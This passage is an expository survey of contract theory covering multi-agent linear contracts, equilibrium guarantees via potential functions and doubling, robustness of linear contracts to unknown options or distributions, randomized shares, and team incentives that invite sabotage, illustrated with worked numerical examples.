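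This remedy can fail when agents have more than one task to choose from. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who can each carry out any combination of their own tasks, where each task has its own cost and the reward depends on all the tasks the agents carry out. The numbers in one of its examples can describe another search for a lost ring. The ring is worth 1 and is equally likely to be in any of sixteen rooms, twelve upstairs and four downstairs. A porter can search all the upstairs rooms at a cost of 0.24, search five upstairs rooms and two downstairs at a cost of 0.1, or do both. A guard can search the four downstairs rooms at a cost of 0.001. The searches are substitutes, since searching a room twice is no better than searching it once.

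Suppose the owner offers the porter a share of 0.33 and the guard 0.005. The porter's expected pay minus cost is as follows:

| Porter's choice | Guard searches | Guard does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| Quick round | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| Both | −0.010 | −0.051 |
| Neither | 0.083 | 0 |

If the porter searches upstairs, the guard's search raises the chance of success by 0.25, which is worth 0.00125 to him and covers his cost. If the porter makes the quick round, he covers two of the guard's four rooms, and searching the other two is worth only 0.0006 to the guard, less than his cost. So there are two equilibria. In one, the porter searches upstairs, the guard searches downstairs, and the owner gets the ring back and keeps 0.665. In the other, the porter makes the quick round, the guard does nothing, and the owner expects 0.29.

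Here the owner can fix the problem cheaply. With a share of 0.009, the guard gains by searching no matter what the porter does, so the porter goes upstairs and the owner keeps 0.661. But Feldman notes that, for some substitutes, the best contract has one equilibrium that pays the principal much more than another, and no contract pays more than the lower amount in every equilibrium.

### Why every contract has an equilibrium

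To show that every linear contract has at least one equilibrium, Dütting and colleagues attach a single number, the potential, to each combination of choices:

*Φ(S) = f(S) − the sum of c_i/α_i over the agents who work*.

If agents have several tasks, *c_i* is the total cost of the tasks that agent *i* carries out. Suppose he changes his choice while the others keep theirs. His payoff is *α_i f(S) − c_i*, so it changes by exactly *α_i* times the change in the potential. He therefore gains if, and only if, the potential rises. At the combination with the highest potential, no agent can raise it alone, so no agent can gain, and that combination is an equilibrium. (An agent with a share of zero never takes on a costly task, so the calculation leaves such tasks out.)

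The same argument shows that if agents change their actions one at a time, each only when he gains by it, they must eventually reach an equilibrium. This is because every change raises the potential and there are only finitely many combinations of actions.

However, a high potential doesn't mean a high payoff for the principal. In the search for the ring, the potential is 0.073 in the good equilibrium and 0.134 in the bad one. The potential divides each cost by the agent's share, which roughly triples the porter's costs, so the combination with the lower-cost search has the highest potential of all.

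The principal could recommend the better equilibrium, but must find it first. With complements this is easy. The principal supposes that every agent takes every action, then lets agents drop actions they would rather not take until nobody wants to drop any more. This gives the largest equilibrium, which is also the best for the principal. With substitutes, *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proves that even with two agents, no fast deterministic algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the best equilibrium of a given contract unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even if the principal finds the best equilibrium, the agents may not follow the recommendation.

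### The doubling lemma

Dütting and colleagues showed that when agents' efforts are substitutes, the principal can guard against bad equilibria by roughly doubling the shares. In the simplest case, each agent either works or shirks. Suppose that under the shares *α_i*, no member of a team *S* would rather shirk while the others work. The team may still not be an equilibrium, because outsiders might want to join. Their lemma states that if the principal doubles every share and adds a tiny amount *ε* to each, every equilibrium under the new shares yields a reward of at least *f(S)*/2.

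To prove it, let *T* be the set of agents who work in any equilibrium under the new shares.

1. Take a member *i* of *S* who is not in *T*. He prefers to shirk, so joining *T* would not pay: (2*α_i* + *ε*) × (*f(T with i) − f(T)*) is at most *c_i*.
2. In *S*, he was willing to bear the same cost for his old share, so *c_i* is at most *α_i* × (*f(S) − f(S without i)*).
3. Together, these mean that he would add to *T* at most half of what he adds to *S*.
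4. Now add this up over all the members of *S* who are missing from *T*. Together they would add to *T* at most the sum of what each would add alone. Their marginal contributions to *S* total at most *f(S)*. So bringing all of them into *T* would raise the reward by at most *f(S)*/2.
5. With all of *S* included, the reward would be at least *f(S)*. So *f(T)* is at least *f(S)*/2.

The proof uses the substitutes assumption only in step 4, where two claims depend on it. Both claims can fail with complements. If a project succeeds when two agents both work and fails otherwise, neither agent adds anything by working alone. It is then an equilibrium for both to shirk, however large their shares are.

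The extra *ε* matters only for agents whose cost of work is zero. Such an agent may belong to *S* with a share of zero, and doubling that share would still give him no reason to work.

When agents can only work or shirk, the principal doesn't need the lemma, since a tiny raise for the chosen team is enough. The lemma is useful because its proof also covers agents with several tasks. Step 1 then compares an agent's tasks in *T* with those tasks plus the ones he has dropped since *S*. Step 2 compares his tasks in *S* with the ones he has kept. The cost of the dropped tasks is the same in both comparisons, so the rest of the proof still holds. The stability condition becomes that no agent wants to drop any of his tasks.

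Doubling can be expensive. If the original shares total *s*, the principal would keep (1 − *s*) × *f(S)* if the agents played *S*. After doubling, it can be sure of only (1 − 2*s*) × *f(S)*/2:

| Total of the original shares | Payoff if agents play *S* | Guaranteed payoff after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 × *f(S)* | 0.40 × *f(S)* |
| 0.25 | 0.75 × *f(S)* | 0.25 × *f(S)* |
| 0.4 | 0.60 × *f(S)* | 0.10 × *f(S)* |
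| 0.5 | 0.50 × *f(S)* | 0 |

So the principal needs a team whose shares are already small. Dütting and colleagues look for a team whose shares total at most a quarter of the reward, and show that a good one exists unless a single agent accounts for much of what the best team achieves, in which case the principal can concentrate on that agent. They conclude that for any team of substitutes, some contract gives the principal, in every equilibrium, at least a constant fraction of what the best equilibrium of the best contract would give. This fraction does not depend on the size of the team.

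In the search for the ring, the smallest shares that support the good equilibrium are 0.32 and 0.004. With slightly more than double these shares, the guard always searches, the porter always goes upstairs, and the owner keeps about 0.35. That is more than the 0.29 the owner keeps in the bad equilibrium, but only a little over half of what the owner gets by raising the guard's share alone. The lemma is most useful for large teams, where nobody can check every combination to find a cheaper change to the shares.

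### Agents who randomise, coordinate or learn

So far every equilibrium has been pure, meaning that each agent makes a definite choice. Three broader kinds of equilibrium allow for chance, and the two proofreaders with shares of 0.3 can illustrate them.

- In a **mixed equilibrium**, each agent randomises independently, and none can gain by changing his odds. If each proofreader reads carefully with probability 2/3, the other is indifferent between reading carefully and not. The page is then clean with probability 0.56, compared with 0.5 when exactly one of them reads carefully.
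- In a **correlated equilibrium**, a random device picks a plan for the whole team and tells each agent only his own part. Nobody who has heard his part can gain by departing from it. For example, the author could toss a coin to decide which proofreader should read.
- In a **coarse correlated equilibrium**, each agent decides before hearing his part. He can either follow the plan, whatever it turns out to be, or commit to one fixed choice, and nobody gains by committing.

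Every pure equilibrium is also mixed, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. When each agent can only work or shirk, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same, because an agent who commits to shirking changes his behaviour only when the plan tells him to work.

Coarse correlated equilibria matter because of learning. Suppose agents face the same contract repeatedly, and each adjusts their behaviour by a rule that leaves them, in the long run, no worse off than if they had always made their best single choice. The frequencies of their combined choices then approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, even if they never settle on a Nash equilibrium. A contract that does well in every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore does well with any agents who learn this way.

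A principal can gain when agents randomise. Suppose each of two agents can work at a cost of 1, and the expected reward is 200 if both work, 180 if only one does and 0 if neither does. In the best pure equilibrium, each agent gets a share of 1/20, both work and the principal keeps 180. With shares of 1/36, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each works with probability 0.9. On average, the reward is then 194.4 and the principal keeps 183.6, 2 per cent more than in the pure equilibrium.

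Babaioff and colleagues proved that when the efforts of *n* agents are substitutes, the principal can earn at most *n* times as much from a mixed equilibrium as from the best pure one. They conjectured that the true limit is the same constant for teams of every size.

### The lifting and robustness theorems

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) proved this conjecture and more in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*. Their lifting theorem covers agents with any number of tasks, both mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, and all XOS reward functions, which include all substitutes. An XOS function arises when a team can follow one of several plans, each agent adds a fixed amount under each plan, and the team uses the plan with the largest total for those who are working.

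The theorem starts from any contract and any of its coarse correlated equilibria. It states that some other contract has a pure equilibrium that gives the principal at least a constant fraction of the same payoff. The proof uses the potential:

1. In the original equilibrium, no agent would gain by always shirking. His share of his average marginal contribution therefore covers his average cost, so his average cost divided by his share is at most his average marginal contribution.
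2. With an XOS reward function, the agents' marginal contributions never total more than the reward. The average potential is therefore at least zero.
3. Now double every share. The costs count half as much in the potential, so the average potential is at least half the average reward.
4. The combination with the highest potential does at least as well as the average. It is a pure equilibrium under the new shares, and its reward is at least its potential. So it yields at least half the original average reward.

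If the shares are multiplied by *γ* instead of 2, the same steps give a fraction 1 − 1/*γ* of the original reward.

The principal must still be able to afford the larger shares, and Dütting and colleagues handle this by cases. If one agent's share is more than three quarters and he produces nearly all of the reward, the principal pays only him and raises his share halfway to 1. If his share is more than three quarters but the others matter too, the principal drops him and doubles the other shares. If nobody's share is more than three quarters, the principal splits the agents into two groups whose shares each total at most three quarters, keeps the group that produces more, and multiplies its shares by 7/6.

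In the worst of these cases, the proof guarantees the principal 1/112 of its original payoff. For agents who either work or shirk, and who randomise independently, the older limit of *n* is tighter for teams of fewer than 112. The new result rules out a gap that keeps growing with the team, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for a team of ten.

The lifting theorem promises only that a good equilibrium exists. The robustness theorem makes every equilibrium good, but it requires substitutes. It starts from a contract with a pure equilibrium *S* and multiplies the shares by *γ*, with a tiny addition for everyone. Let *R* be the average reward in any coarse correlated equilibrium under the new shares. No agent gains by committing to what he did in *S*. The proof divides each agent's gains and costs by his share and adds them up over the team:

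- the agents' current marginal contributions total at most *R*;
- the contributions they would make by returning to *S* total at least *f(S) − R*;
- the costs of returning, divided by the new shares, total at most *f(S)*/*γ*.

Since agents don't gain by returning, *f(S) − R* is at most *R* + *f(S)*/*γ*, so *R* is at least half of (1 − 1/*γ*) × *f(S)*. Doubling the shares (*γ* = 2) guarantees the principal at least a quarter of the original reward. The doubling lemma guarantees half, but only in pure equilibria. If the shares are too large to multiply, the principal again drops some agents or pays only one.

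Together, the two theorems make it possible to convert the best coarse correlated equilibrium of any contract into a pure equilibrium of a second contract, and then to convert that into a third contract whose coarse correlated equilibria are all good. For substitutes, one contract can therefore come within a constant factor of the best outcome that any contract allows, whichever equilibrium the agents reach. The constants in the proofs multiply to about 25,000, so the result shows that the loss stays bounded as teams grow, but a principal would want a much smaller factor in practice. The principal would also need a good contract to start from, which the algorithms for choosing a team can supply.

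### Where the guarantees fail

Without substitutes, the two guarantees come apart:

| Reward function | How much more can the best coarse correlated equilibrium pay than the best pure one? | Can one contract always secure a constant fraction of the best payoff in every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | A constant factor at most | Yes |
| XOS | A constant factor at most | No |
| Subadditive | A factor of order √*n* | No |
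| Complements, one task per agent | No more | No |
| Complements, several tasks per agent | No limit | No |
| Unrestricted | No limit | No |

*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives an example with an XOS reward function in which no contract does well in every equilibrium. Suppose there are 100 agents. The expected reward is 0.02 if one agent works, and 0.01 times the number of workers if two or more do. Work costs each agent 0.00005. If all of them work, each adds 0.01 and needs a share of 0.005, so the principal keeps half of a guaranteed reward of 1. But if only one agent works, a second would add nothing, so no share can persuade him to join. Dütting and colleagues showed that every contract in this example has an equilibrium with at most one worker, so the principal can be sure of no more than 0.02. With *n* agents, the limit is 2/*n*.

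The doubling lemma fails here at step 4, because each of the 99 missing agents would add nothing alone but together they would add 0.98. The lifting theorem still holds because it requires only that the marginal contributions total no more than the reward, and here they total exactly 1. Feldman lists as an open question whether an algorithm could still do well for XOS functions against a weaker standard, such as the most any contract can guarantee.

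With subadditive functions, where two groups never achieve more together than separately, even the lifting theorem fails. Dütting and colleagues gave an example with 2*n* agents, who each have an effort cost of 2/(3*n*), and two helpers who work for free. When all 2*n* agents work, half of them have a marginal contribution of 2 and the other half 1, and the two halves switch depending on whether exactly one helper is working.

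If the helpers make definite choices, the shares needed add up to exactly 1, and the principal keeps nothing. If each helper tosses a coin, every agent expects to contribute 1.5 and the shares add up to 8/9. This saves money for the same reason as the secret offers to the piano movers. The principal keeps the remaining ninth of the reward, which is not scaled to 1 in this example and grows with √*n*. With 20,000 paid agents, the principal keeps about 23, compared with at most 6.5 in any pure equilibrium.

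Ezra and colleagues proved that for subadditive functions the gap never grows faster than √*n*, even for coarse correlated equilibria. If one agent alone can produce roughly 1/√*n* of the reward, the principal can hire just that agent. If nobody can, the whole team's costs must be small, because no agent's cost exceeds his share times the reward he could produce alone, and the shares total at most 1. The principal then divides the team into about √*n* groups of about √*n* agents and offers every member of one group a share of 1/(4√*n*), or about a quarter of the reward in total. At least one of the groups yields a reward at least of order 1/√*n* times the whole team's. Everyone in the group gets the same share, so requiring equal pay reduces the principal's profit by at most a factor of order √*n* when the reward function is subadditive.

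With complements and only one task per agent, the principal gains nothing by randomising. It can ask everyone who ever works in a coarse correlated equilibrium to work all the time. Each then contributes at least as much as before, so the old shares are still sufficient. This improves only the best equilibrium, and everyone shirking may still be an equilibrium.

If agents have several tasks, a coarse correlated equilibrium can beat every pure one by an unlimited factor. Suppose an engineer can do a small job at a cost of 0.075 and a large one at a cost of 0.85, and an assistant can do a third job at a cost of 0.025. The expected reward is 1 if all three jobs are done and 0.55 if only the engineer's two are done. It is 0.1 if the large job is done without the small one, or if only the small job and the assistant's job are done. Otherwise it is 0. To get all three jobs done in a pure equilibrium,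 the principal must give the engineer 17/18 of the reward and the assistant 1/18, which leaves the principal nothing.

Now suppose that a random plan calls for all three jobs with probability 0.8 and for none otherwise, and that the engineer's share is 0.925. When the plan calls for work, he would rather do only the small job, which would earn him 0.0175 instead of 0. He could do this under the rules of a correlated equilibrium, so the plan is not one. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, his only way to do the small job alone is to commit to it every time, even when the assistant is idle and the small job earns nothing. He would lose 0.001 on average by doing so, so he follows the plan, and the principal keeps about 0.016.

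When reward functions are unrestricted, the gap can be unlimited even between mixed and pure equilibria, with just four agents who either work or shirk. In both examples, the ratio is infinite because the principal gets nothing in the best pure equilibrium. It gets only 1 or 2 per cent of the reward in the randomised equilibria.

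## Why pay a fixed fraction rather than a more elaborate formula?

When a project can only succeed or fail, no contract beats a linear one. But most projects have more than two possible outcomes, and a principal who knows all the agent's options can then usually earn more with a formula tailored to those options.

Suppose a company's salesman can stay at home, make a routine visit to a customer, or prepare thoroughly before visiting. The figures come from an example by Dütting and colleagues.

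| Salesman's choice | Cost to him | Chance of a small order (worth 1) | Chance of a large order (worth 7) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine visit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Thorough preparation | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

With a share of 1/4 he makes the routine visit, and with a share of 1/2 he prepares. The company keeps 3 in both cases, and no other share leaves it more. If it instead pays him 3 for a large order and nothing for a small one, he is still willing to prepare, but his expected pay is 2.5 and the company keeps 3.5. A small order is three times as likely after a routine visit as after thorough preparation, so paying for small orders makes the routine visit more attractive.

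A contract that sets the best payment for each result can look absurd. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, give an example with six possible results, worth between 1 and 5.2. The best contract pays the agent about 3.93 if the result is worth 5, about 2.04 if it is worth 5.1, and nothing if it is worth 5.2. A salesman with such a contract would gain by hiding or cancelling orders. Small changes in the probabilities of the results can also change the best contract a lot.

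The salesman's company loses a seventh of its best payoff by paying a fixed share. Dütting and colleagues proved that when an agent has *n* options, the best possible contract earns the principal at most *n* times as much as the best linear one. The loss is large only if the agent has many options and both their costs and their expected rewards differ enormously. Even then, linearity is not the main cause, because any contract that never pays less for a better result can fall short of the best one by a factor of *n* − 1.

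A fixed share also pays the agent more than necessary when the worst result is worth something. Suppose a salesman brings in 1 without effort and 3 with effort, at a cost to himself of 4/3. To get him to work, the company must give him two thirds of everything he brings in, which leaves it 1. If it gave him two thirds of only the amount above 1, he would still work and it would keep 5/3, the most any contract allows. From here on, we assume the worst result is worth nothing.

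### An agent with unknown options

Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear rules are popular because they are robust, and doubted that a standard model could show this. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, showed it in a model where the principal knows only some of the agent's options.

In the earlier single-agent example, the agent can work at a cost of 0.1 and then succeeds half the time. A share of 0.2 was enough to make him work when his only other option was to shirk, and it left the principal an expected 0.4. If he also has a costless shortcut that succeeds one time in twenty, then at a share of 0.2 working leaves him nothing after his cost and the shortcut leaves him 0.01. He takes the shortcut, and the principal expects 0.04. A contract's guarantee is the principal's expected payoff in the worst case, over every set of options the agent might have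 that includes the ones the principal knows about. A share of 0.2 guarantees nothing, because the principal's payoff approaches zero as the shortcut's chance of success does.

A larger share guarantees something. Let *E* be the expected output of the option the principal knows, *c* its cost and *α* the agent's share.

1. The option the principal knows would leave the agent *αE − c*.
2. Whatever he chooses instead must leave him at least as much. Costs are never negative, so his expected pay is at least *αE − c*.
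3. His pay is a fraction *α* of the output, so expected output is at least *E − c/α*.
4. The principal keeps the rest, which is at least (1 − *α*)(*E − c/α*).

The principal cannot count on more than this, because the agent might have a costless shortcut that produces barely more than *E − c/α*. Multiplied out, the guarantee is *E + c − αE − c/α*. Raising the share increases *αE* and reduces *c/α*, and the two effects balance when *α²* equals *c/E*. The best share is therefore √(*c/E*), which gives a guarantee of (√*E* − √*c*)². With *E* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the share is about 0.45 and the guarantee about 0.15.

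| Share | Lowest expected output the agent might choose | Guarantee | Payoff if he takes the option the principal knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| 0.447 | 0.276 | 0.153 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.10 |

A principal who chooses the best guarantee more than doubles the agent's share, and receives about 0.12 less if there turns out to be no shortcut. The guarantee changes slowly near its peak. A share of 0.3 secures about three quarters of the maximum guarantee and leaves the principal 0.35 if the agent works, so a principal who thinks shortcuts are unlikely may prefer this share.

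### Why no other contract guarantees more

The company's contract with its salesman, which pays 3 for a large order and nothing for a small one, leaves him 0.5 after his costs. Suppose he could also call an old customer at no cost, with a slightly more than one in six chance of a large order and otherwise no order. He would earn slightly more than 0.5 this way, so he would stop preparing. The company would then expect about 7/6 − 1/2 = 0.67 after paying him, which is all this contract guarantees.

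Now suppose the company pays 3/7 of the value of every order, small or large, so that the contract is linear. The salesman can then count on 0.71 instead of 0.5, because a routine visit pays him more. The company still keeps 4 for every 3 he receives, so its guarantee rises to 4/3 × 0.71 = 0.95. The best share, about 0.58, raises it to 1.07.

Carroll's proof turns any contract into a linear one by the same kind of change.

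1. Plot the contract's payment for each result against what the result is worth. The expected output and expected pay of any action are then an average of these points.
2. The principal knows only that the agent's expected pay will be at least what he can secure with the options it knows. Among the averages that meet this condition, find the one that leaves the principal least.
3. Draw a straight line through that worst point, with every plotted payment on the line or below it.
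4. Use the line as the contract. It never pays less than the old contract, so the agent can count on at least as much as before. Along the line, the principal's payoff rises with the agent's pay, so its guarantee is at least as high as before.
5. If the line pays something for a worthless result, take that fixed sum off every payment. The agent's choices stay the same and the principal saves money.

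Step 5 relies on limited liability, which keeps the line from falling below zero when the result is worthless. If the agent could owe money, the principal in the earlier example would sell him the project for 0.4 and be sure of that amount whatever other actions were available to him. Carroll also found that the principal cannot raise its guarantee by offering the agent a menu of contracts.

### When the principal knows only the averages

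Dütting and colleagues gave a different reason for linear contracts. Their principal knows the cost and expected reward of every option, but not how likely each result is. The company would know that a routine visit brings in 4 on average and thorough preparation 6, but not how often the orders are small.

A linear contract works even if the company doesn't know how orders are distributed, because expected pay under a share depends only on the average. With a share of 1/2, the company keeps 3 on average whatever the distribution. The contract that pays 3 for a large order is riskier. Suppose small orders never happen, and a routine visit brings a large order with probability 4/7 while preparation brings one with probability 6/7. The averages are still 4 and 6, but the salesman now expects 0.71 after costs from a routine visit and 0.57 from preparing. He therefore doesn't prepare, and the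 company keeps only 2.29 on average.

In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Zuo (2026) gives a short proof that no contract can beat the best linear one on this test. If only the best and worst results ever occur, a contract's payments for the results in between make no difference, so the contract has the same effect as the straight line joining its two end payments. That line does equally well for every other distribution with the same averages, and the principal can again drop any fixed sum. Zuo extends the result to an agent with several tasks, each with its own measure of output, where the best guarantee comes from paying a separate rate for each measure.

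This argument supports the shares from the earlier sections more directly than Carroll's does, because the best share stays the same when the principal doesn't know the distribution, while it rose from 0.2 to 0.45 when the principal didn't know the agent's options. Carroll also warns against using his result to justify the common practice of assuming full knowledge and then allowing only linear contracts. In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues extended the argument based on averages to teams. If the principal knows the expected reward *f(S)* for every set of working agents, but not the distribution behind it, some linear contract gives the best guarantee. The formula for the smallest share, cost divided by marginal contribution, therefore also applies to projects with many possible results. As with other partial implementation results, the proof assumes that the agents play the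 equilibrium that is best for the principal.

### Agents who do not know the odds

In Zuo's theorem about teams, the distribution of output is uncertain for the agents too. Each agent chooses how much effort to make, and everyone knows the average output that any combination of efforts produces. Zuo looks for efforts that form an ex-post robust equilibrium, meaning that they remain a Nash equilibrium whatever the distribution of output, as long as it has the right averages. The theorem makes two assumptions:

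- Every agent is essential, so output is zero if any one of them makes no effort.
- Even when everyone makes the greatest possible effort, average output is below the maximum, so there is always some room for luck.

Unless every agent is paid a fixed share of output, with or without a lump sum on top, the only ex-post robust equilibrium is for nobody to make any effort.

Suppose a team can produce between 0 and 10, and one member gets a bonus if output reaches 8. If output is certain and the planned efforts produce 5, he loses nothing by letting it slip to 4.9. If they produce exactly 8, slacking would lose him the bonus, as in Holmström's target contract. But suppose output is 10 with probability 0.79 and otherwise close to zero, whether the average is 8 or 7.9. He can then let the average slip from 8 to 7.9 without reducing his chance of the bonus. For any plan that involves effort, some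 distribution of output gives him a reason to slack.

This standard is very demanding because it rejects any plan that fails under even one distribution, however unlikely. The theorem therefore does not imply that teams with bonuses will stop working. Shares do not rule out idleness either, since everyone shirking is still an equilibrium when every agent is essential.

### Drawing the share at random

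Carroll compared contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the share with the best guarantee is above zero, the principal can guarantee more by drawing the share at random and telling the agent the result before he acts.

Suppose the same agent, with *E* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, gets a share of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a share of 0.25 with probability 0.4. Let *z* be the expected output of whatever he would choose with the high share, and *x* the expected output of whatever he would choose with the low one.

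1. With the high share, he can secure 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15 after his cost.
2. With the low share, he could still do what he does with the high one, and would lose only the difference in pay, 0.25*z*. So his payoff with the low share is at least 0.15 − 0.25*z*.
3. His payoff with the low share is also at most his pay, 0.25*x*. So 0.25*x* + 0.25*z* is at least 0.15, and *x + z* is at least 0.6.
4. The principal expects 0.4 × 0.75*x* + 0.6 × 0.5*z* = 0.3(*x + z*), which is at least 0.18.

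No single share guarantees the principal more than 0.153. A lottery between a low share and a high share guarantees more, because the same set of options has to be bad for the principal at both shares. If the agent produces little with the low share, he must produce more with the high one.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best lottery over shares. When the principal knows one option, the lottery's guarantee is the maximum of (*αE − c*)/(−ln(1 − *α*)) over *α*, and the maximizing *α* is the highest share in the draw. For this agent, the guarantee is about 0.219, 43 per cent more than a single share can secure, and the draw ranges from 0 to about 0.56. A little over a quarter of the time, the agent gets a share below 0.2, too small to make the work that the principal knows about worth his while. As the cost of that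 work approaches its expected output, the lottery's advantage over a single share grows without limit.

The agent still receives a linear contract when the principal chooses the contract by lottery. Kambhampati and colleagues showed that in any lottery over a finite number of contracts, replacing each contract with a linear one does not lower the principal's guarantee. They also found that the principal has no reason to switch contracts after the draw, because every share in the lottery gives it the same payoff against the worst set of options.

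Drawing the agent's share by lottery is a hedge for the principal if the agent's options are already settled at the time of the draw. If he looks for shortcuts after seeing his share, his options can depend on it, and in the worst case the lottery is no better than a single fixed share. A firm that hired several people this way would also, by chance, pay them different shares for the same work.

### Are worst cases a sensible test?

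In the worst case behind the figure of 0.153, the agent has a shortcut that is unknown to the principal, takes no effort, and succeeds 28 per cent of the time. Carroll agrees that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce so much without effort. He shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows the least effort needed to produce any given expected output. But if that minimum also depends on how variable output is, the best contract can include the square of output.

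The result is the same if the principal fears just one hidden option, as long as that option could be anything. The proof fails if the hidden options can only be slight variations on the ones the principal knows. The model also does not suit an agent who can profit greatly from misbehaviour itself, for example by stealing the output, because then no contract guarantees the principal anything.

*When are Robust Contracts Linear?* (Walton and Carroll, 2019) defends the worst case as a way to make robustness precise, not as a description of how people decide. Suppose an agent receives a quarter of the output and has some option that would leave him at least 1,500 after costs. Whatever he chooses, his quarter must then be worth at least 1,500, so the principal's three quarters are worth at least 4,500. This guarantee holds however likely bad shortcuts are. The worst case is needed only for the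 stronger claim that no other type of contract guarantees as much.

That stronger claim depends on what the principal is unsure about. Walton and Carroll consider a principal who contracts with a supervisor, who then hires the agent. Linear contracts still give the best guarantee if the supervisor knows all the agent's options, but not always if the supervisor knows only what the principal knows. Kambhampati and colleagues list several related models in which the contract with the best guarantee is not linear.

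*Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) judges contracts by their average performance, rather than their worst case, for a principal who is unsure what type of agent it faces. According to the paper, a linear contract earns the principal an amount comparable to the largest possible surplus if this uncertainty is great enough. If the principal is nearly certain about the agent, the best contract can earn it far more than any linear one.

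## What can a principal guarantee when a team has options he does not know?

An agent who works alone can disappoint the principal only by choosing a less productive option than the principal hoped. In a team, an agent may also have options that benefit him at a colleague's expense. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends Carroll's worst-case test to teams. The agents know everything that each of them can do, while the principal knows only some of it and again judges each contract by its guarantee.

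The principal may also see more than one overall result, for instance each agent's output, and pay can depend on anything the principal observes. An earlier draft of the paper (Dai and Toikka, 2017) gives the example of a large airline with many cabin crews whose members keep changing. Each crew knows the aircraft, passengers and delays better than head office does, so the airline wants one pay scheme that works in all these situations.

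### A prize that invites sabotage

The draft begins with a tournament, in which the agent with the higher output wins a prize. Suppose a firm has two salesmen, Karl and Leo. Each can call customers all day at a cost of 10 and sell 100, or stay idle and sell nothing. The firm pays 40 to whoever sells more, or 20 to each if they tie. If Leo calls, Karl gets 10 after costs by calling and nothing by staying idle. If Leo is idle, Karl gets 30 by calling and 20 by staying idle. So both call, and the firm keeps 160.

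Now suppose each man can also poach the other's customers, at no cost to himself. A lone poacher picks up one small order and drives the other customers away, so his colleague sells nothing. If both poach, nobody buys anything. Their payoffs are as follows, with Karl's first:

| | Leo calls | Leo stays idle | Leo poaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl calls | 10 and 10 | 30 and 0 | −10 and 40 |
| Karl stays idle | 0 and 30 | 20 and 20 | 0 and 40 |
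| Karl poaches | 40 and −10 | 40 and 0 | 20 and 20 |

Poaching is each man's best choice whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, the firm sells nothing and still pays out 40, so it would have done better to offer no prize. Edward Lazear warned in 1989 that tournaments reward sabotage. Dai and Toikka show that options like these can ruin any tournament, whatever the size of the prize and whatever else the agents can do.

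### Contracts that align the agents' interests

Dai and Toikka say that a contract aligns the agents' interests if it pays each agent a fixed sum plus a fixed multiple of a single team score. The multiples can differ between agents, but none can be negative. Equivalently, no two agents ever disagree about which of two gambles over results is better, although one may be indifferent.

The tournament fails this test, and so do separate commissions, since Karl would rather see his own sales rise than Leo's. Some team bonuses fail too. Suppose a team's revenue can be anything from 0 to 10. Karl receives a tenth of it, and Leo receives 1 if it reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Neither man's pay falls when revenue rises, but they disagree about risk. Karl prefers a guaranteed revenue of 9, which pays him 0.9, to an even chance of 10 or nothing, which pays him 0.5 on average. Leo prefers the gamble,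 which pays him 0.5 on average, because a revenue of 9 pays him nothing.

Dai and Toikka proved that a contract that does not align the agents' interests never guarantees the principal more than paying them nothing would. Paying nothing guarantees him a positive profit only if he knows of a way for the agents to produce output at no cost to themselves.

Separate commissions show how the proof works. Suppose each salesman gets 30 per cent of his own sales, and Karl has a trick that raises his sales by 10 and lowers Leo's by 20. Karl earns 3 more and Leo 6 less. If Leo can reply with a similar trick, both end up selling 10 less and earning 3 less than at the start. The principal cannot rule out that they have a long series of such tricks, ending with no sales. For any contract that fails the test, Dai and Toikka construct such a series and choose the results of all other combinations of actions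 so that no agent wants to undo a step. Under an aligned contract the series cannot start, because no change in the results raises one agent's expected pay while lowering another's.

The proof needs an extra step if one result is best for every agent, as when both salesmen sell as much as possible. If reaching that result takes effort, the worst case includes an option that takes no effort and gives a result almost as good. The agents prefer that option, and the series starts from there. If reaching the best result takes no effort, the principal could have had it without paying anyone.

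### Why partners should use fixed shares

Partners who divide all their revenue have even less choice of contract. If revenue is zero, limited liability and budget balance mean that everyone gets zero, so an aligned contract cannot include fixed sums. Each partner's pay is then a fixed multiple of the team's score, so the partners always divide revenue in the same proportions.

Dai and Toikka proved that some contract with fixed shares guarantees at least as much surplus as any other way of dividing the revenue. Other divisions can still beat fixed shares when everyone's options are known. In the partnership of Anna, Ben and Clara, for example, revenue was 8 instead of 10 only if Anna shirked, so the partners could agree to split 10 equally and to give her nothing if revenue was 8.

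When a team may have options the principal does not know, this agreement rewards framing a colleague. If Ben finds a way to bring revenue down to exactly 8, Anna gets nothing and he gets 4 instead of 3.33. With equal shares, he would lose 0.67 by lowering revenue to 8.

### What shares guarantee

Fixed shares do not stop free riding, so the partners can still lose something to hidden options. To find out how much they can lose when the shares add up to 1, Dai and Toikka use the potential, which is the expected reward minus the sum of each agent's cost divided by his share.

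1. Among the combinations of choices the partners are known to have, find the one with the highest potential, and call that potential *U*.
2. Hidden options only add combinations, so the highest potential among all of them is at least *U*.
3. The combination with the highest potential is an equilibrium.
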